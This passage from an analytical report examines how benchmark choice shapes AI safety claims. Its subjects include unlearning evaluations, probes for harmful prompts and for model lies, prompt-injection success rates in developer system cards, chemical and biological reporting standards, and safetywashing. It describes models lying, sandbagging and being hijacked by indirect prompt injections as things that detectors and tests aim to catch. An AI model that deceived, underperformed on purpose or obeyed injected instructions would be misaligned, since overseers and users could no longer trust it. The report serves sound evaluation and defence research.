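| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (5th) |
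| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8th) | 0.87 (1st) |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

(The paper prints 0.58 in the last cell too, but the two scores give 0.47.)

SimNPO treats the answers to be forgotten as examples of what the model should not write. GradDiff, which Deeb and Roger also tested, reverses ordinary training on the forget set while continuing it on other data. Leaving privacy out of the ranking moves GradDiff from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth.

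Comparing the methods with the retrained model explains the reversal. The retrained model's forgetting score is only 0.31, because a model can assign some probability to a correct answer without having learned it. SimNPO's score is almost the same. GradDiff scores three times as high, so it has left the model worse at these questions than a model that never saw the data. In the ranking without privacy, six of the eight methods beat the retrained model. Ranking them above it makes no sense if the aim is to match the retrained model, though GradDiff's lead is real if the aim is to suppress the knowledge.

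Even with privacy included, a simple average of the three scores would also raise GradDiff's rank, putting it second with 0.59 to SimNPO's 0.65. The team's tuning probably affected GradDiff's privacy score. They chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because measuring privacy requires a retrained model, which developers rarely have. This favours settings that forget too much.

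RMU did well on a benchmark it wasn't designed for. Its utility, however, was the lowest of the eight methods.

### Leaks outside the final answer

TOFU, MUSE and WMDP examine a model on its own, but many companies use models as agents that search databases and call other software. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an agent and gave it invented personal details, such as a date of birth. They put each detail in only one place: the weights, the prompt or a searchable document store. They counted a leak if the detail appeared in any of six outputs: the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' replies, the retrieved text, the final answer or a summary that they asked the agent to write.

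In one case, a filter removed a date of birth from the agent's answer, but the database's reply to the agent still contained the full date. A test of the answer alone would have recorded the date as forgotten.

When the secret was in the prompt or the document store, the agent leaked it on 22% to 86% of queries, although TOFU and MUSE would have detected no leak. A good TOFU score therefore doesn't prove that a company's whole system has forgotten someone. The result is weaker evidence against the unlearning methods, because most of them edit the model's weights, and that can't delete a record from a database. The leak rate was also measured for an observer who can read the agent's whole working record, which an ordinary user may not be able to do.

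The results for secrets stored in the weights are a fairer test of those methods. Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested 20 published methods and found none that demonstrably removed the secret. With some, the agent still gave the secret when asked, a failure that TOFU and MUSE would also have detected. Others made the agent unusable. One method, which trained the model to refuse, withstood every extraction attempt, but the researchers could not verify that the knowledge was gone. The only technique that made the agent forget selectively corrupts the input before the model reads it and leaves the weights unchanged.

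The best method also changed with the base model, so a paper that tested only one of Llama, Qwen and Mistral could have recommended a method that was not the best for another of the three.

### When one benchmark is enough

Researchers who work on hazardous knowledge can reply that a poor score on a privacy benchmark does not count against their methods. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which builds on RMU, describes WMDP as the specialised standard for such knowledge, unlike datasets about privacy or copyright. Deeb and Roger support part of this argument. A membership attack estimates whether a text was in the training data, which they say is the wrong question for preventing misuse. Matching a model retrained without that text would not make anyone safer if the retrained model could still help someone make a weapon.

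It seems reasonable for a paper on hazardous knowledge to leave out TOFU and MUSE, and for a paper on deletion requests to leave out WMDP. Reporting one benchmark is legitimate when the paper states its aim, the benchmark measures that aim, and the reason for omitting the others would still apply if the method had done well on them. Li and colleagues followed this principle within WMDP. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities, and they said so.

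Even a suitable benchmark supports only the claim it tests. Near-chance accuracy on WMDP shows that a model fails multiple-choice questions when asked directly. Showing that nobody can recover the knowledge also requires a recovery test, and showing that the model is otherwise unharmed requires results from neighbouring subjects such as virology.

Yoon and colleagues ask papers on data deletion to include a model retrained without the disputed data, or the best practical substitute, such as a copy saved before that data entered training. In their example, a developer trains a model on another company's worked solutions to maths problems without permission. If the solutions made the model better at maths in general, a model that refuses to answer those particular problems has not unlearned them. Evaluators would have to check on new problems whether it still does better than a model trained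 without the solutions.

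## Probes of a model's internal activations: few datasets and weak baselines

The main detector that Fomin tested was a probe that scores each prompt by a weighted sum of the model's internal activations:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. Such a probe takes very little extra compute to run, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. But Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations at each point, and a probe that can use all of them may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples.

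Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would help. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The one Fomin used for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ × number of active features

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is the pattern of activations it stands for. The first term is the error in rebuilding the original activations, and λ sets how strongly training discourages extra features.

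Some features seem to match ideas that a person would recognise, such as living rooms or Italy. If others match danger or violence, a probe could detect harmful intent from a few of them. Such a probe would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data, so it might do better on unfamiliar data. In 2024 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for such probes, but they had tested the probes on only one dataset, about the misuse of biology.

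### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of texts, each labelled with the answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The main tests used the model Gemma-2-9B. The sparse probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The researchers trained the ordinary probes with five methods, ranging from logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum like the one above, to small neural networks.

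Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether someone who already has the ordinary methods would gain by adding the new one. For each dataset, an imaginary practitioner picks the probe with the highest AUC on validation data, which is separate from the final test data. The gain is then

test AUC of the pick from all methods − test AUC of the pick from ordinary methods only

They call this the "quiver of arrows" test. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result got slightly worse. This can happen when a probe scores best on the validation data by luck.

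Sparse probes had seemed most likely to help when the data was poor, so the team tried four harder settings.

| Setting | Change | Average result with sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Imbalanced data | "Yes" examples make up 5% to 95% of the data | No meaningful gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
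| Shifted data | Test texts translated, reworded or made harder | Worse than logistic regression |

In the last two settings, the validation data would have been a poor guide to the test data, so the team compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression. The shifted data is the closest test of the original hope, but it covers only eight datasets. In one, the task was to spot the phrase "living room", and a single feature's AUC fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 after translation into French because it responded to the English words rather than the idea.

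### Why the design resists cherry-picking

Researchers can choose among many published autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B. If they trained a probe on each and reported the best test score, selection inflation alone could make sparse probes look better than ordinary ones. In the quiver test, the practitioner has to choose a probe before seeing its test score, so a lucky test score can't affect the choice. The test also compares against the ordinary methods as a group, which makes the baseline strong, and the average includes the datasets on which the new method did badly.

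The protection was incomplete because Kantamneni and colleagues narrowed down the autoencoders by their average test scores, which could have helped the sparse probes. They also read the activations at the layer where ordinary probes did best, which could have helped the ordinary probes. Selecting autoencoders by test score probably mattered little, since each average covered all the datasets.

The same experiments could easily have supported a paper favourable to sparse probes. When all probes read only the activations at the end of the text, the sparse probe won on 2.2% of datasets. Bricken and colleagues had instead used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this only for the sparse probes, the sparse probes won 19.6% of the time. Once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

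The three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins on 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60 datasets for the whole-text tests. Based on these counts, a group that tried five random datasets would have a 68% chance of at least one win against the weaker baseline and a 38% chance against the stronger one. With a win against either baseline, the group could publish a true result in favour of sparse probes.

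Bricken and colleagues' ordinary probe had also used the whole text, taking the highest value each raw activation reached in it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly, probably because a single raw activation rarely represents anything meaningful on its own. They suggest that the earlier advantage came from this weak baseline or from the choice of dataset, but they couldn't check because they didn't have access to that dataset.

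Their own early findings changed in the same way. One feature seemed to detect mistakes in a well-known grammar dataset, because it was active on ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the dataset's labels. Finding these mistakes looked like a real use for sparse autoencoders until the team found that logistic regression pointed to the same kind of mistakes, although the feature still classified the mislabelled sentences better. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers call their results "substantially more negative" than those in a post from a few months earlier.

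### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were useful in practice. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the team's results on detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on HarmBench requests and ordinary harmless instructions, some of them disguised with jailbreaks. To test the probes on unfamiliar data, they used prompts from other sources, including AdvBench, and jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put an alarming sentence into capital letters.

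The plain probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A sparse probe with a single feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a plain probe on its reconstructions of the activations, the probe's AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar weakness in autoencoders tested on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

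An autoencoder may also have features for the accidental patterns that a sparse probe was supposed to avoid. In an early version of the training data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so one of the best features for detecting harm responded to question marks. Smith and colleagues used the autoencoder to help clean the data before the main comparison, which also benefited the plain probe.

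This was only one task, and sparse probes could hardly have done better on it, since an AUC of 0.999 leaves almost nothing to improve. The unfamiliar data may also have been fairly easy. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, and Fomin's probe did much worse on such requests when it was trained on neither dataset. Smith and colleagues say that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much. They moved away from basic research on sparse autoencoders because several other groups had also found little benefit, but they still expect the method to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

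### A different model reverses the order

Fomin's overall results on malicious prompts seem to agree. On Llama-3.1-8B, with each dataset left out of training in turn, the plain probe had an AUC of 0.912 and the sparse probe 0.838. But the sparse probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets, including AdvBench, WildJailbreak and the Enron emails, by an average of 2.2 points. On the other eight it was less accurate by an average of 11.3 points, including a gap of 37 points on BIPIA, a set of mostly hidden instructions. A paper that used only the first nine datasets could have reported that the sparse probe was more accurate on all of them.

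On Gemma-3-27B the overall order reversed.

| Model | Accuracy of plain probe | Accuracy of sparse probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

Two researchers using the same datasets, each with only one of these models, would have reached opposite conclusions without discarding any results. Researchers often have little choice of model for this work because few models have a published autoencoder.

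There are two reasons for caution about the Gemma result. First, Fomin also gives an AUC of 0.920 for a probe on that model, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 68.3% unless the alarm threshold was badly placed or the two figures come from different layers. If the threshold was badly placed, the plain probe may have ranked the prompts well despite its low accuracy. Second, the autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B was newer than those in the two 2025 studies, so the reversal may come from the autoencoder and not the model. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight but not statistically significant improvement over time.

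### One probe on ten sets of lies

Developers also want to use probes to detect when a model is lying. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a plain probe on simple facts paired with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probe detected more elaborate deception, such as concealing insider trading, with an AUC above 0.96.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a probe in the same way on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets of lies. Some of the datasets came from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection built to test lie detectors on several kinds of deception. The team also trained specialised probes, using instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The last column gives the best specialised probe's AUC on each dataset.

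| Kind of deception | General probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading a user of a false claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Standing by a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on purpose in a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average over all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The general probe averaged about 0.72 on the other five datasets. Reporting only the top row would give a selection inflation of 0.295, close to the 0.25 the formula predicts for ten results with this much scatter. The 0.374 is worse than guessing because the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. In one example, a model playing a company spokesperson gave a truthful answer that hurt the company, and the probe flagged it as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect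 that the probe reacts when a model departs from what its role calls for.

The 0.797 also reflects selection, because the team picked each winner after seeing its score. To check this, they chose a probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. On artificial lies of a known kind, the matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases, but an operator would still have to know in advance what kind of lie to expect.

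Natarajan and colleagues looked for one probe to use everywhere, and the best they found averaged only 0.721. But they chose it using examples from three datasets, none of which involved lying about known facts under pressure. They might have found a better all-round probe if they had used more varied examples.

### Lies on instruction and lies from training

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared two ways of making a model lie. In the first, they instructed the model to lie about a fact it knew. In the second, they trained the model to hold a belief and deny having it. One such model assumed that the user was a woman and chose French word endings accordingly, but when asked, it said it didn't know the user's gender. They tested three lie detectors: the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, their own "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers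 whether it lied, and a classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
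| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A paper that tested only instructed lies would make the detectors look promising, especially as all three tended to do better on more capable models. On trained lies, the comparison between the two probes depends on the measure. The Did-You-Lie probe has much higher balanced accuracy, but both probes have the same AUC, so its lead seems to come from a better-placed threshold rather than from better ranking of lies above honest answers.

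Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues originally reported catching at least 96% of lies with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens (words or parts of words), not the average score for each answer that the paper described. With this corrected, the detection rate was 73.2%.

A low score on trained lies doesn't always mean a detector is bad, because the model may not be lying. A model trained to call the sky green may come to believe it, or may repeat the phrase automatically. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of trained models from earlier work, including some used in Liars' Bench, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. For their own models, they kept only examples in which the written reasoning revealed the model's hidden belief. This selection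 favored a fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning, which scored 0.82 on the trained lies.

Detectors that aren't probes also do worse on unfamiliar lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models to recognise lies in 12 settings. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies they were trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. On those other kinds, the trained detectors barely beat the same model when it was simply asked whether the answer was a lie, and larger models asked the same question often did better without any training. If Hopkins and colleagues had left out the unfamiliar lies and the larger models, they could have reported a large improvement.

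## Which safety results AI developers publish

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a report, known as a system card or model card, on how it tested the model's safety. The company chooses the tests, the settings and the older models to compare it with, and no outside reviewer has to approve its choices.

### The cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

The table compares two system cards from September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests.

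| Kind of test | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and harmful requests | Its own fixed set of attack prompts, and its own adaptive attackers over several turns | Its own single-turn and multi-turn tests |
| Prompt injection | Its own automated attacks, and a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan | Several tests, all with results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 |
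| Over-refusal | Its own tests, plotted against safety on harmful requests | Its own tests, on which the model "rarely" over-refused |

OpenAI's jailbreak and prompt-injection tests for Astra include none of AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT or AgentDojo, the public benchmarks that researchers used for many of the defences in earlier sections. Readers therefore can't compare Astra's results with those of a published defence. They also can't tell whether Astra or Opus 5.5 resists jailbreaks better, because each company used its own prompts and its own definition of a safe answer. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* had already described standardised evaluations of responsible AI as rare among the major developers.

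Google has published fewer figures that readers can compare. In the card for Gemini 3, which is no longer its newest model, Google claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections". According to VentureBeat, Google reported improvements over previous models but no absolute attack success rates for different uses of the model or for repeated attempts. A relative improvement is hard to interpret without a starting point, because an attack success rate that halves may have fallen from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%.

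Companies publish some unfavourable results, though they decide what to measure. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless answers than Opus 5 in single-turn tests, mainly on requests about illegal substances, and did worse in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. In November OpenAI followed Astra with two new models, described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes OpenAI's admission that it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and adjusted what both models refuse as a result.

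### A shared benchmark with two sets of figures

Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark comes closest to a common test. It measures how often indirect prompt injections get an agent to do something harmful. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. The first column of figures comes from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and the second from OpenAI's card for Astra.

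| Model | Comparison published with Opus 5 (July) | OpenAI's comparison (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different scores in the two columns, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with the 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from competitions that Gray Swan held in the first months of 2026, and the July comparison may have used a different selection. In OpenAI's comparison, Astra's rate was 31% of Sol's. If that ratio also held in the July comparison, Astra would score about 6%, which is better than Muse Spark but about three times the rate for Opus 5. This estimate is rough because it relies on one shared model, and OpenAI's figure is for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

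The reported success rate depends as much on the number of attempts as on the choice of attacks. In the July comparison, attacks on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% with 15. For an earlier model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, and a company could truthfully quote any of these three figures.

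The figures also change with the test. On OpenAI's own indirect prompt injections, Astra resisted 99.79% of queries on average, an attack success rate of about 0.2%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate was 8.5%. OpenAI published both figures, but a news story or sales page may have room for only one.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic also reported a 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%.

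### Two scores on the same day

The gap between set-ups can be even larger in tests of capability. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments and measures how well it works out what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day of the model's release. Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context during a long task.

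The Foundation uses 62.7% to compare models from different companies. The higher score is still informative, because a customer who builds on OpenAI's features may get performance closer to it. But OpenAI's statement that Astra "saturates" the benchmark is true only of the second set-up. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index that turns 28 system cards from nine developers into trading cards, lists Astra's result as 99.9 without the lower score.

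### How the tests change from one card to the next

A benchmark is saturated when every model scores near 100% on it, so it can no longer show which model is better. OpenAI has given saturation as the reason for several changes.

| Earlier test | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of harmful requests | Introduced harder ones based on real conversations |
| StrongREJECT | For GPT-5.2, removed every prompt on which all its models had been consistently safe |
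| Two prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling" | Dropped both by the time of GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.2 card that it had filtered StrongREJECT. Suppose a filter removes 800 of 1,000 prompts because all the company's models pass them. A model that passed 980 of the original prompts would fall from 98% to 90%, and one that passed 970 would fall from 97% to 85%. Both models would look less safe, and the gap between them would grow from one percentage point to five. The filtered and unfiltered scores are both correct, but a reader can't compare the filtered scores with StrongREJECT scores from elsewhere.

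The case for dropping the two prompt-injection tests is less clear. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on the connectors test, which was therefore saturated. But Sol scored only 0.910 on function-calling, failing about one time in eleven. OpenAI may mean that Astra had since reached the top score on that test, but readers can't check this without a final score.

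Old tests also remain useful after models start passing them, because a later model can get worse. The instant version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on the filtered StrongREJECT set. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to a real decline on some requests about illegal activity. OpenAI says in the Astra card that it retests its models against jailbreaks found in earlier periods, so a test that no longer distinguishes new models can remain in use internally.

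Results can also change when the questions stay the same. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores in different cards are generally not comparable. It also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 19 days after publishing the card, because it had configured the test wrongly.

### Tests built from older models' failures

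OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for Astra came from automated attackers instructed to defeat past GPT models. Its harder tests of harmful requests came from cases where existing models had not yet given ideal answers. Both choices make the tests demanding but also put the older models at a disadvantage in the comparison.

In an extreme example, two equally safe models each fail against 10% of attacks, but not the same ones. If the company builds a test entirely from attacks that worked on the older model, that model refuses 0% of them and the new one refuses about 90%. The gap is smaller in real tests because an attack that worked on one model often works on the next. OpenAI acknowledges that the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected for this reason.

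The same problem could affect a result in *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published two days before the release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attackers wrote those prompts against Sol or its predecessors, some of the 32.5-point gain reflects how the company assembled the test.

There is better evidence that Astra improved. Half of the fixed jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, and Astra's refusal rates were high across these tests. Astra also outperformed earlier models against adaptive attackers that differed considerably from those used in training. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which OpenAI did not write, the attack success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The improvement is probably real, but it may be smaller than OpenAI's own tests suggest.

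### Chemical and biological tests under the STREAM standard

Developers also test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A low score on these tests is reassuring, so less thorough testing can make the model look safer. A company that prompts its model badly, or leaves on the safeguards that block dangerous answers, will underestimate what a determined user could get from it.

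McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting such tests after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the test's construction and scoring, the methods used to bring out the model's full ability, the model's performance, the comparison with people, and the interpretation of the results. The standard grades how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are.

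In October 2025, three of its developers applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). They judged whether each report met each applicable criterion fully, partly or not at all. Two of them usually graded a test independently, and then all three settled the differences. They also invited the companies to object.

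For its best-documented test, Anthropic's report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Much of the missing information would have been easy to supply, since 16 of 23 criteria had been at least partly met somewhere in the three reports. No report met the other seven. Reed and colleagues single out three:

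- an example question from the test
- a full account of how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities
- a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

The choice of test format can hide a rise in a dangerous ability. OpenAI tested o3 on troubleshooting problems in virology, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point difference that a reader of OpenAI's system card would have missed. This isn't evidence of concealment, because OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommendation for the harder version only afterwards.

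A comparison can hide as much as a test. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models, which showed steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. (For the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

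The review covers three reports, all from spring 2025, and the reviewers had helped write the standard they graded companies against. They also chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so the average report was probably worse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the Hugging Face website in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% had fields about safety. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested it. More popular models did not have better documentation.

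Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative list of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than they expect. This would make it harder for a company to dismiss alarming scores after seeing them. They don't want the list to be binding, because developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole and to revise their interpretation later.

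Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi agreed with Anthropic's decision but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

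### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company can also make safety progress look larger by choosing tests on which more capable models generally score higher. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing", in a paper of that name. They examined which safety benchmarks measure something separate from general ability.

They began with the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary capability benchmarks, and put each benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible:

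capability score of a model = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Here z₁ is the model's standardised score on the first benchmark and w₁ is the weight the analysis gives it. Finally, they ranked the models by this capability score and by safety benchmark score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near 1 means the safety benchmark puts the models in almost the same order as a test of general ability would.

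Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, including ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The correlation was much weaker for other benchmarks, including some for social bias. It was negative for WMDP, which tests knowledge of hazardous subjects, because more capable models know more about them and therefore count as less safe. The correlation also depended on the metric. A measure of whether a model's confidence is justified correlated closely with capability if it also rewarded correct answers, but much less if it measured calibration alone.

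A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect whatever the cause, so the improvement has value even when the correlation is high. But a safety method, or a company's care, shouldn't get credit for a gain that would have come from a larger model anyway. Taori and colleagues addressed a similar problem in image recognition by measuring how far a classifier's robustness exceeded what its ordinary accuracy predicted. The same correction would work here if companies published enough scores to make the equivalent prediction.

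Prompt injection shows why the correlation with capability is worth checking for each test. Within the GPT-5.6 family, resistance follows capability. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of scenarios for Sol, the most capable version, and in 30.4% and 43.9% for Terra and Luna. But the rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 20.8%, almost the same as Sol's. If Sol and the Claude models are about equally capable, something other than capability must explain most of the difference in their resistance. OpenAI also reported that jailbreak resistance declined in the GPT-6.2 models, which shows that this kind of safety doesn't automatically rise with capability.

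### Why developers don't publish everything

Publishing some details of a test about weapons could help people who want to build them. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and recommend that a developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Reed and colleagues add that a company can usually publish one example question with the dangerous parts removed. Anthropic published no example question from its private 33-question test about biological weapons, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

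Keeping questions private also stops them from leaking into training data, although Reed and colleagues think publishing a single example poses little risk. They suspect that companies sometimes withhold their testing methods for commercial reasons too, and again suggest an outside check.

Internal tests may fit the product better than academic benchmarks do. OpenAI bases its harder tests on real conversations, so they can cover failures that its users encounter but those benchmarks may miss. But outsiders can't verify a private test, and a company that writes its own test can keep adjusting it.

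Publishing several tests together needn't cost much. OpenAI considers HealthBench Professional more informative than the three other versions of HealthBench, but reported all four "for completeness". After an adjustment for the length of the answers, the gains of Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol were:

| Version | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 4.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.5 |
| HealthBench | 1.3 |
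| HealthBench Consensus | 0.0 |
| Average | 2.3 |

If OpenAI had published only its preferred version, selection would have inflated the result by about two points, close to the size of the average gain. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for preferring that version, and readers can now judge that argument.

Outside testing can reduce developers' control over which results are published. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chip maker NVIDIA. It covers prompt injection, chemical and biological risks, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control, but it also sells private evaluations to AI companies. It publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and releases the results for others to examine.

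## How to report across benchmarks, and what that can hide

Researchers can limit benchmark selection by deciding what to test before they see any results, and then publishing everything they find.

### The procedure

1. State the claim and its limits. "Our defence stops jailbreaks" covers more than any set of tests can. "Our defence lowers the success rate of single-prompt jailbreaks in English" tells readers which benchmarks are relevant. Benchmarks are often vague about this themselves: Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of their 210 (34%) specify which risks they don't cover.
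2. Choose the benchmarks before running any of them, using a rule that someone else could apply, and publish the list. Fix the metric, the judge, the baseline and the versions of all models at the same time.
3. Publish every result, and explain any benchmark that had to be dropped.
4. Give the average, the spread and the worst result.
5. Measure the cost to harmless use on the same model with the same settings, including false alarms, needless refusals and lost ability.

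The second step covers small technical choices because they can change a score. In late 2024, government testing bodies from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same model the same maths test and got different results. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), they traced the difference to how their software read the answers and the maximum length it allowed. Under the STREAM standard, reports on chemical and biological tests should include similar details.

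For the hypothetical defence with five benchmarks, the fourth step would give an average attack success rate of 29%, a standard deviation of 17 points and a worst result of 48%.

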